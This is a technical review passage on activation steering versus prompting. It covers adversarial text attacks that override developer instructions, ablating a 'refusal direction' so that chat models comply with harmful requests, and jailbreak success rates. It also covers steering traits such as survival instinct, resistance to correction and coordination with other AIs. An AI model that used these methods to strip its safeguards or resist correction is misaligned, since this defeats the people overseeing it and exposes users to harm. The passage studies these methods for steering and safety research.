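However, prompting works better against the user's text when it suppresses a concept than when it elicits one. In the earlier topic test, the user asked for the concept and the developer's prompt banned it, and the prompt scored 1.447 on Gemma-2-9B. In the reverse test, the user banned the concept and the developer's prompt asked for it, and the prompt scored 0.080 on the same model. The bans have nearly the same wording in both tests, because the template for the users' requests closely follows the one Wu and colleagues used for their system prompts. The model seems to follow the ban whether the developer or the user writes it.

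One reason may be that leaving a concept out is easier than including it. The concepts are unrelated to the questions, so a model that ignores both instructions will usually leave the concept out anyway. The topic test also had no baseline, so some of the 1.447 may not be due to the ban. Still, a mild request from the user was enough to override a written instruction to include a topic, while written bans on topics remained effective against similar opposition. If anything, this makes prompting harder for steering to beat at suppression than at elicitation, at least until the user attacks the ban itself.

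### Attackers that search for the right words

Real attackers can keep trying until something works. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested controls against such attackers. They attribute the fragility of prompting to the fact that the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model through the same channel.

They illustrate this with a model trained on two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Let c be the text so far and f the source that it seems to come from. The model's prediction for the next token is then

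p(next token | c) = Σ p(next token | c, f) p(f | c)

where the sum runs over the two sources. The last term is the model's guess about the source. It depends on c, so anyone who adds text can change it, and a few Reddit-like sentences may be enough to make the model write like Reddit. If f came from a separate input that the text couldn't affect, the prediction would simply be p(next token | c, f), with no guess to manipulate.

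A system prompt is part of c, so the user's text can outweigh it. A steering vector is closer to a separate input, but the model never learned to rely on it during training.

Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-3B with a control channel. They cut the training text into segments of about 256 tokens, labeled the features in each one with a sparse autoencoder, and grouped the features into 844 units. Before the model predicted a segment, a separate network used the channel to give it some of the units that the segment would contain and some that it would not. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the preceding text was less reliable for prediction and the model depended more on the channel. The main model can read the channel but can't write to it. In use, the model predicts the units for its next segment, and the developer can change them.

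The tests covered elicitation only. The developer's control had to get a concept into the answer, while an attacker added text to the end of the request to remove it. Castillo and colleagues used several attacks, including these:

- **Text search:** A language model proposes up to eight additions for each concept, keeping a new one only if it lowers the concept score.
- **Trained attacker:** A small language model trains for 40 steps against each concept, with a reward for removing the concept and none if the answer becomes too garbled.
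- **Artificial tokens:** The attacker adds four tokens whose vectors need not match any real word, and optimises their numbers directly. This requires access to the model's internals.

The table gives only the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over 50 concepts. The starting scores come from the text-search test and vary by up to 0.05 in the other tests.

| Control and model | Before | Text search | Trained attacker | Artificial tokens |
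|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Prompt, SmolLM3-3B | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| LoRA, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Difference in means, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Prompt, Pythia-2.8B with extra training | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Control channel, Mancelle-3B | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |

Text search removed nearly all of the effect of prompting on two open models, Qwen and SmolLM3, bringing their scores close to the roughly 0.28 they get with no steering. A single proposal halved Qwen's score. The attack also raised Qwen's fluency score from 1.56 to 1.71, presumably because the model no longer had to work an unrelated concept into its answers.

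The steering vector kept 84% of its score under text search, but this figure is less impressive because the vector steered few concepts to begin with. Castillo and colleagues count a concept as steered if it starts with a concept score of at least 1 and a fluency score of at least 0.5. On Qwen, difference in means met this standard for only 12 of the 50 concepts, compared with 39 for prompting. The trained attacker then defeated 6 of the vector's 12 concepts and 37 of prompting's 39, so the vector was more robust on the concepts it did steer. Difference in means was also one of the weaker methods on AxBench, and the comparison includes no RePS or PrOSV vectors.

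The result for Pythia, an older open model, shows that written instructions don't have to be this fragile. Castillo and colleagues trained it on 361,018 conversations in which a written instruction named a concept and the answer expressed it. Prompting then kept 85% of its score under text search and ended with the highest score in that column. Pythia had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of instruction that the test uses, and the other attacks still lowered its score considerably. But the result suggests that a model can learn to keep following the developer's instruction when other text contradicts it. Qwen's result shows that general skill at following instructions doesn't give a model this ability.

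The control channel was the most robust overall. The trained attacker defeated only 2 of its 37 steered concepts. But the channel offers no special protection against someone who can edit the activations, because such attacks weakened it about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. It also has to be part of the model from the start of training, so developers can't add it to an existing model.

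### What the robustness costs

A vector that can override the user's text can also interfere with everything else the model is doing. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports how the controls from the reverse test affected tinyGSM8K, a small set of arithmetic word problems. The models had to solve the problems while the control elicited an unrelated concept, and no user opposed it. Here is the percentage of correct answers:

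| Control | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Full-sequence vector | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Full-sequence vector at half strength | 28.4 | 59.1 | 77.6 |

The most robust vectors did by far the most damage. Full-sequence vectors trained by language modelling were hardly better, scoring 10.7% on the 2B model. Some errors were counted because, for concepts about programming, the model wrote correct code instead of working out the number. But prompting was graded the same way and lost only a few points on the larger models.

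The damage was smaller on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, tinyMMLU. The full-sequence vector lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 54.0% to 37.8%, while prompting left it almost unchanged at 53.7%. Arithmetic accuracy may fall more because the model writes out several steps, the vector disturbs each one, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

Halving the steering factor recovers much of the accuracy on the larger models but removes the robustness. Against opposing users, the half-strength vectors scored 0.049, 0.171 and 0.141 on the three models, about as badly as prompting. So even though steering bypasses the text, it has to be strong enough to outweigh what the user wrote.

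Prompt-only vectors offer a better compromise. On all three models, they were more robust and more accurate at arithmetic than a full-sequence vector at 80% strength. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, they scored 0.775 against opposing users and got 79.2% of the arithmetic right, compared with 0.716 and 25.9% for the full-sequence vector. But they still lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points more than prompting did, and that loss applies to every request, including those from users who don't oppose the control.

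These losses in ability were measured for elicitation, and Wu and colleagues report no comparable test for their suppression vectors. The suppression score would not show such a loss, because the judge rates whether an answer is fluent and on topic, not whether it is correct. The 27B model, which scored 0.734 under attack, could therefore be making the same kind of arithmetic errors.

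## Removing refusal by deleting a direction

Refusal is a clearer test of suppression than the topics in AxBench. An unmodified chat model refuses nearly every harmful request and almost no harmless ones, and these rates serve as baselines for measuring suppression and elicitation, respectively. Arditi and colleagues tested both in 2024, and most later work on steering refusal responds to their findings.

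### One direction that works both ways

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Yi families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating a single difference-in-means direction in each model largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

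Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If refusals stop when the component is removed, the model was relying on it. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient, which it is if adding it makes the model refuse requests it had no reason to refuse. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If the model needed some direction to write coherent sentences at all, ablating it would stop refusals, but adding it wouldn't cause any. If the model had several separate routes to refusal, adding the direction for one might be enough to cause refusals, while ablating it would leave the others working.

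*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating random directions left refusal intact in all but the smallest model, so general damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the loss of refusal.

Steering can therefore both induce and suppress refusal, so these results don't show that suppression is easier than elicitation. The symmetry is partly due to selection, because Arditi and colleagues considered only directions that could do both, and from those chose the one that suppressed refusal most.

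What the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. In the four models they checked, it already separated harmful from harmless requests before chat training. But deleting it doesn't remove all of the model's information about harm. When the researchers gave Llama-3 8B a list of five requests and asked which it should reject, it picked the same three whether or not the direction was ablated, although the ablated model's reasons didn't make sense. The ablated model could also still write a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the ablation doesn't work by blocking particular words.

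A model can also stop refusing without doing what it was asked. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B with the direction ablated explained that the Earth is round, which did not count as a refusal by this measure. The researchers therefore also had a second model rate whether each answer was safe.

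### What the study says about prompting

Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with two kinds of adversarial text: jailbreak prompts that people had written and strings that a program had optimised to stop refusals. They didn't try a plain instruction to stop refusing, so their study doesn't directly test steering against instruction.

The comparison used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a classifier judged the attack successful. Both kinds of text attack ran with the model's default system prompt.

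| Model | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt | Human-written jailbreaks | Strings optimised for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 0.1 | 34.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 28.4 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 31.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | 42.2 | not tested |

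With the system prompt in place, the optimised strings suppressed refusal better than ablation on Llama-2 and about as well on the two Qwen models tested with both methods. But each string came from a separate search for one request, so we can infer little from these results about what a developer could achieve with a standing instruction.

Text can also suppress refusal through the same direction that steering uses. Arditi and colleagues examined one optimised string that suppressed refusal of many requests on Qwen 1.8B. The string reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The result covers only one string on one model, but it suggests that prompting and steering sometimes make the same internal change.

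The first two columns show that a system prompt can counteract ablation. On Llama-2 7B, the default system prompt cut the success rate from 79.9% to 22.6%, while on Qwen 7B it made little difference. The obvious explanation is the wording, since Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

Arditi and colleagues checked this by giving the Llama-2 prompt to the ablated Qwen models. The success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B. They then tried 12 system-prompt settings, including no prompt, on both 7B models. The success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% on Qwen (5.9 points). The choice of system prompt mattered on Llama-2 but had little effect on Qwen, and the researchers suggest that Llama-2 may simply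 be more responsive to system prompts.

If the ablation keeps the component at zero throughout the model, the system prompt must restore refusals without using that component. The direction is therefore necessary for most of the refusals Llama-2 produces without a system prompt, but not for all the refusals it can produce when a system prompt tells it to be careful.

The text that competes with steering can also come from the model itself. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering a reasoning model away from refusal worked in 39% of cases when they left its earlier reasoning in place and in 70% when they removed it.

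Later work on unnecessary refusals doesn't supply the missing comparison either. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses ablation to stop models from refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On a difficult set of such questions, ablation raised the share that Llama-2 7B answered from 14.8% to 65.6%. Using Llama-2's default safety prompt instead lowered the share to 8.6%, but that prompt asks for more caution. The natural comparison would have been a prompt telling the model to answer harmless questions even if they sound alarming, which might well have raised the share.

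### Side effects

Ablating the refusal direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Some smaller models lost more accuracy. Qwen 7B's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on MMLU, and from 48.1% to 41.8% on arithmetic word problems.

These losses are small compared with the collapse in arithmetic under the most robust elicitation vectors. The tests differ, but ablation plausibly does less damage because an arithmetic problem gives the model little reason to refuse, which leaves little to remove. An elicitation vector, by contrast, is added at the same strength whatever the question.

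Arditi and colleagues also limited side effects by rejecting directions whose ablation noticeably changed the model's response to harmless requests. Without that filter, the side effects could be much worse. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the difference-in-means directions were unusable because their side effects were too large.

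The choice of operation matters too. Arditi and colleagues also suppressed refusal by subtracting the vector. Here are the results for Llama-3 8B. The last column shows how well the model predicts harmless answers it wrote before the intervention. It is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Intervention | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers rated safe | Loss on its own harmless answers |
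|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |

The two methods suppress refusal equally well, but subtraction disturbs ordinary text far more. The model typically gives each token of its own answer a probability of about 82% without an intervention, 81% under ablation and 64% under subtraction. The probability was lower under subtraction than under ablation in all 13 models. This is because harmless requests already have a low component along the direction, so subtraction overshoots, as described earlier.

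Wang, Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they added a vector to elicit refusal. Addition made the models more cautious but lowered their scores on general tests, while ablating unnecessary refusals lowered them by about a point at most. The difference seems to come from the operation rather than from whether the goal is to suppress or elicit refusal, because subtraction also suppresses refusal and does much more damage than ablation.

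Prompting a model to be cautious can also make it less accurate. In the same study, the safety prompt lowered Llama-2 70B's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 53.7% to 45.3%, while ablation left it at 53.5%.

Ablation did consistently lower scores on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions. Scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest of each family. Many of the test's questions involve conspiracy theories or stereotypes, where a truthful answer resembles a refusal. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. With the direction ablated, it called this "the eternal question" and offered possible reasons for a cover-up. When Wang, Hu and colleagues instead added the refusal vector, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 45.3 to 64.6 in one setting,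 apparently because the model declined to answer more often.

Some of this loss is avoidable. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the usual direction reduced the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the trained one reduced it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average with the trained directions. The usual direction evidently encoded something besides refusal.

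### How many directions does refusal have?

One direction may be enough to control refusal without being the only one that can. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for others and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. An N-dimensional cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular to each other and the weights λ are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. A two-dimensional cone is the fan of directions between b₁ and b₂. Each direction in the cone should elicit refusal when added and suppress it when ablated. The weights can't be negative because a negative one would push against refusal.

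The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The fit got worse with more dimensions, because more of the directions in the cone had little effect. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers and so more room for separate directions.

Deleting one of five perpendicular directions can remove refusal, even though each of the other four also produces it, because perpendicular directions can still influence each other as the activation passes through the layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers.

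They therefore looked for directions that don't affect each other in this way, and found several. Those found later were less effective on their own. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together suppressed refusal better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This suggests that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, and that ablating the difference-in-means direction disrupts many of them at once.

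### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those that ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary information, or ask about the model's childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, covering safety, missing abilities, missing information and unnecessary refusals. The directions were related but clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

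For elicitation, the choice of direction hardly mattered. On a balanced test, each unmodified model refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had no clear effect on Qwen 7B and a weaker effect on Llama-3 8B.

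The choice of direction mainly affected the kind of refusal. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made the model emphasize that it was an AI, while the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for two directions, one for refusing for lack of knowledge and one for refusing on safety grounds. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, by an amount that depended on the model family, and changed the reason the model gave.

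The choice of direction mattered much more for suppression. In a test on a mixed pool of requests, deleting a direction computed from all 11 sets together removed 87.1% of refusals on Qwen, 69.5% on Llama-3 and 81.1% on Gemma. None of the 11 separate directions did as well, and the best of them removed only 14.1% on Gemma.

Some of these low figures are hard to reconcile with other results. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. Yet in the mixed pool, ablating that direction removed only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of refusals on the three models. Arditi and colleagues had largely stopped the same Qwen and Llama-3 models from refusing harmful requests by ablating one direction. I trust the broad pattern more than the individual percentages.

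That pattern makes suppression harder than elicitation. An intervention can make a model refuse by triggering one route, but to stop a refusal it has to block every route that the request can trigger. Wang, Hu and colleagues had found that ablation can also block too much. When they ablated a direction computed from unnecessary refusals, Llama-2 7B answered all of the difficult harmless questions, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. Removing the direction's overlap with ordinary safety refusal brought that compliance down to 3.1%, but the model then answered only 65.6% of the difficult harmless questions.

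### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions addition and ablation each need to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if using more directions, up to t, makes it easier both to induce and to suppress, and using more than t adds little. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows or avoids refusal as intended.

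One study compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first comes from safety training, and the second from an instruction in the prompt to refuse every request, so that the model declines even to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion.

A single direction was enough both to induce safety refusals by addition and to remove them by ablation, as in the 2024 study. Ablation worked even when the prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, so the strong effect of Llama-2's system prompt seems specific to those models rather than general.

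Ablating the safety directions did little, however, to stop models from obeying the instruction to refuse everything. The researchers then computed new directions for refusal in general from refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions, but even five of these did not give reliable control. On Llama, using more directions improved elicitation up to about three, but ablation remained ineffective. On Qwen, ablation reduced refusals, but with three or more directions it also began to make the answers incoherent.

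Here a written instruction elicits refusal, and steering mostly fails to suppress it. Steering worked much better in the earlier tests on formatting rules, where the text also asked for the behaviour being suppressed. One difference is that those tests used subtraction, which has an adjustable strength, while Wang, Miehling and colleagues tried only ablation for suppression. By default they applied it only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have added the removed component back. But the same limited ablation stopped safety refusals, so the instruction probably does produce refusal through a different or more widely spread representation.

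## Steering on top of a written instruction: excluded words and discouraged traits

Most of the comparisons so far treat prompting and steering as alternatives, but a developer can also ban a concept in the prompt and steer against it at the same time. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested this combination on single words in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. Steering often kept a word out when a written ban alone would have failed. The vector that worked best came from the opposite instruction, to include the word.

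### Making a vector from an instruction

Stolfo and colleagues build each vector from the change an instruction makes to the model's activations. They run the model on a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without an added instruction, and subtract the plain prompt's last-token activation from the longer prompt's. They average these differences over many requests to get a difference in means, which they rescale to a direction u of length 1.

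The strength of the edit depends on the activation. If h is the current activation and z̄ is the average component along u on prompts that contain the instruction, they add cu, where

c = z̄ − h·u

This moves the component to exactly z̄. It is the same operation as Marshall and colleagues' correction to ablation, except that the target average comes from prompts with the instruction rather than from examples without the behaviour. For excluded words, the shift was sometimes too weak to change the output, so the researchers tried several fixed strengths, using the shift's average size as a guide.

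Each word needs its own vector, but 20 requests are enough to make one, even if they are unrelated to the word. The researchers tested the word vectors on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and on Gemma 2 2B. Their test prompts came from IFEval, a public set of requests with instructions that software can check. They split up requests that listed several keywords, which gave them 86 prompts asking for a word and 117 forbidding one. Unlike in AxBench, a clumsy mention counts as much as a graceful one, because the software only checks whether the word appears in the answer.

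### Why a ban makes a bad vector

The obvious way to exclude a word is to build a vector from instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer", then add it. Stolfo and colleagues did this first. To see what the vectors would do, they multiplied them by the matrix that normally turns the model's final activation into word scores. These are some of the tokens that the vectors promoted most on Phi-3:

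| Banned word | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|
| fish | fish, aqu, marine |
| books | books, book |
| Europe | European, Europe |
| water vapor | water, agua |
| adult | youth, child, children |
| hypothesis | instead, invece (Italian for "instead") |

In most of the published examples, the vector pointed towards the banned word or closely related words, so adding it would make the model more likely to write the banned word. The vectors for "adult" and "hypothesis" were exceptions.

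The researchers solved this by computing a vector from requests to include the word and subtracting it. In validation runs on Phi-3, this consistently kept out more words than adding the ban's vector did, with a better trade-off between accuracy and text quality. This comparison matters because the word scores are only a rough guide. They show what a vector would do if it went straight to the output, ignoring any layers in between.

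A simplified picture explains why the ban's vector points the wrong way. Suppose that each vector is the sum of two parts:

- ban vector = mention of the word + instruction to leave it out
- inclusion vector = mention of the word + instruction to use it

Adding the ban vector adds the mention of the word, while subtracting the inclusion vector removes it. Subtracting one vector from the other would cancel the mention, but then nothing would identify the word. A general "leave it out" signal is only useful if the model can connect it to a particular word. The model can do that when it reads the full instruction, but an averaged vector may not preserve the connection.

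The model seems to represent a written ban partly as a mention of the thing banned. Phi-3 still left out the forbidden word more often with a ban than without one. But *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that naming a forbidden word sometimes raises its probability.

By contrast, Stolfo and colleagues did add a vector made from the ban for IFEval's rule forbidding commas. They found a layer at which this improved compliance in seven of eight combinations of model and setting, although they had only eight validation prompts per rule. The ban uses the word "comma" rather than the punctuation mark, so promoting that word wouldn't put commas in the answer.

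### Including a word and excluding it

Subtracting the inclusion vector reduced the use of unwanted words both with and without a written ban. In one case, the user asked for the steps to document something in SAP, a business software package, and added "Do not use the word step." The model's guide ended with "By following these steps" without steering and "By following this comprehensive guide" with steering.

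The improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.01) on both models when there was no ban, but on Gemma and not Phi-3 when there was one. None of the improvements in inclusion met this standard, perhaps partly because there were fewer inclusion prompts.

Stolfo and colleagues report their accuracies only in charts, so the figures here are approximate. In a test on Phi-3, they varied the strength of exclusion from 0 to −150, and accuracy rose with strength. It stayed between about 60% and 90% when the prompt didn't ban the word, and started higher but stayed below 100% when it did. With neither steering nor a ban, the model therefore left out the word in at least about 60% of its answers, which is another case of suppression starting from a high baseline.

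The validation runs used the same 276 question-word pairs for both directions, which allows a closer comparison. GPT-4o chose words that were likely to appear in the answers. The table gives the range of accuracies across the settings tried, the average push calculated with the formula, and the strength the researchers chose.

| Model and goal | Accuracy | Push from formula | Chosen strength |
|---|---|---|---|
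| Phi-3, include | 80–95% | 42 | 40 |
| Phi-3, exclude | 30–70% | 52 | −100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, include | 88–94% | 74 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 2B, exclude | 20–60% | 55 | −120 |

These words were likely to appear anyway, so inclusion accuracy started near the top and exclusion accuracy near the bottom. The lower accuracies for exclusion therefore don't show that steering is worse at excluding words. If a word normally appears in 80% of answers, raising exclusion from 20% to 60% is a much bigger change than raising inclusion from 80% to 94%.

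Inclusion needed about the steering strength that the formula suggested, while exclusion needed about twice as much. On both models, the strength chosen for exclusion was the largest in the search, so a higher strength might have worked better.

Excluding a word may need stronger steering than including it, because a single mention anywhere in the answer counts as including it. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the word could appear, each with an independent probability of 5%. The word then appears in 64% of answers. To include it in 90% of answers, steering has to raise the probability at each place to about 11%, roughly double. To exclude it from 90%, steering has to lower the probability to about 0.5%, a tenth of what it was.

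Steering did less to reinforce positive instructions about format, such as writing in JSON or using a particular language. Without any instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to 30% across four models. A written instruction alone produced 60% to 90% compliance, and adding steering noticeably helped only two of the four models. The combination worked more reliably for length, where the instruction sets a limit. Adding a brevity vector significantly improved Phi-3's compliance at every limit from one to five sentences.

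### Checks on the answers

A word can disappear because steering has made the answer incoherent, so Stolfo and colleagues used two quality checks. In one, they rejected any choice of layer and strength that produced text with suspiciously low perplexity, meaning text that another language model could predict too easily. Such text is often repetitive. On Gemma, none of the inclusion settings failed this check, but the worst exclusion setting produced such text in roughly 30% of answers. Exclusion needs a stronger push, which evidently lowers the quality of the text.

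They then had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, and use them to grade Phi-3's answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4o didn't see the instruction about the word, so it graded only how well each answer dealt with the original request. At the chosen strengths, steering for or against a word lowered the average score by at most about 0.03, although quality gradually fell as the researchers steered harder against a word.

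The questions can detect some factual errors. In one of the formatting tests, a steered answer listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen colonies, and its score fell from 0.8 to 0. But the questions are a less demanding check than the arithmetic tests described earlier, and the researchers didn't test whether subtracting a word's vector affects reasoning.

Later work tries to avoid choosing a fixed steering strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* describes a method that amplifies the instruction by rescaling the model's stored information about the text it has read. At each step, the method compares the steered predictions with the original ones and adjusts the strength to keep the output plausible.

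### Words and concepts

A developer who only wants to keep the word "step" out of a model's answers can do so without steering. A program can search each answer for the word and have the model write another draft if it appears, or block the word's tokens as the model writes. Either method takes less work than computing a vector and is more reliable than a written ban. The finding about ban vectors matters more for concepts that no word list can capture, such as flattery or a political slant.

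The word experiments don't show that subtraction works for such concepts, because the software checks only for the word itself. An answer that replaces "fish" with "trout" and "salmon" passes. We also don't know how much of the subject would disappear if we subtracted a vector made from the instruction "include the word fish".

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes a more direct way to target a word's meaning. It builds vectors by asking the model to guess a word from clues that evoke the word without naming it. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it uses one prompt with clues for "bank" (money, finance, teller, account) and another with clues for "treasury" (money, finance, bonds, reserve).

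The resulting vector pushes the model away from one word and towards another. This could help with suppression because plain subtraction doesn't specify a replacement, so the model may write an unrelated word, as Madsen and colleagues saw.

### Steering against a trait that the prompt discourages

A word filter can't catch traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B on six traits, with steering factors from −2 to +2. They combined each factor with a system prompt that encouraged the trait, one that discouraged it, or none. This design comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023).

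The test has 50 multiple-choice questions per trait, each with two answers, one of which matches the trait. The score is the average probability the model gives the matching answer. One question asks whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang. Agreeing counts as corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the model.

The table shows results for ordinary difference-in-means vectors. Lower is better in the left columns, where the developer wants to suppress the trait, and higher is better in the right columns, where the developer wants to elicit it. In each direction, Pham and colleagues report whichever of the two factors did better on the test questions, which slightly favours steering.

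| Trait | No control | Suppress: prompt | Suppress: vector | Suppress: both | Elicit: prompt | Elicit: vector | Elicit: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
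| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Negative steering further reduces a trait that the prompt already discourages, provided the prompt hasn't already eliminated it. It lowered survival instinct from 0.44 to 0.23 and sycophancy from 0.53 to 0.43. It didn't improve on the prompt for corrigibility or immediate reward, whose scores were already about zero. On sycophancy, the vector worked better without the discouraging prompt than with it, so combining the two doesn't always help.

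On average, prompting and steering were about equally good in each direction. Adding the vector to the prompt also helped about equally in both directions. It removed 28% of the trait that remained after the discouraging prompt, and it closed 27% of the gap between the encouraging prompt's score and 1.

When the prompt and the steering vector opposed each other, the vector usually had the larger effect. The average was 0.37 with no control, 0.31 with an encouraging prompt and negative steering, and 0.49 with a discouraging prompt and positive steering. Steering could also override text in both directions in the earlier tests of opposing users.

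The prompts were not especially strong. Each was a single sentence, and some had little effect. The prompt against sycophancy, "You think for yourself and are always truthful", left the score at 0.53. The prompt encouraging hallucination lowered it from 0.29 to 0.20. The prompt against corrigibility, by contrast, told the model never to let its user change it or its goals, which comes close to stating the answers to the test questions. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have worked better in their study.

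Their results on Llama 2 13B were less even. They tested seven traits, using only factors of −1 and +1. Adding the vector under an encouraging prompt raised the average from 0.66 to 0.80, while subtracting it under a discouraging prompt lowered the average from 0.46 to 0.37. Most of that reduction came from corrigibility, which fell from 0.53 to 0.32, and refusal, which fell from 0.74 to 0.41. The other five traits each changed by 0.05 or less.

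Subtraction also lowered Llama 2's performance on general-knowledge questions more than addition did. On questions with two options, the unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the vectors for six of the traits lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.61, while adding them left it between 0.62 and 0.65. A fall to 0.57 is nearly half the model's margin over guessing. For refusal, addition lowered the probability and subtraction did not.

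### What multiple choice leaves out

When a test offers only two answers, discouraging one is almost the same as encouraging the other, because a model that stops choosing the sycophantic answer has to choose the independent one. The vector also comes from the contrast between the two answers. In an essay or a conversation, a model can drop a trait without adopting its opposite. The similar averages for Gemma may therefore reflect the test's format more than a similarity between suppression and elicitation.

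A score based on one answer's probability can also fall because the model has stopped answering properly. This is a concern with Pham and colleagues' own method, HiDRA. It maps the activation to a much longer list of numbers by random multiplication, shrinks the negative numbers, adds the vector there and maps the result back.

The extra step can reveal differences that an average misses. Suppose a component is equally often 3 and −3 on examples with a trait, and equally often 1 and −1 on examples without it. Both averages are zero, so the difference in means is zero. If we multiply the negative values by 0.1, the averages become 1.35 and 0.45, and the vector's value for that component becomes 0.9.

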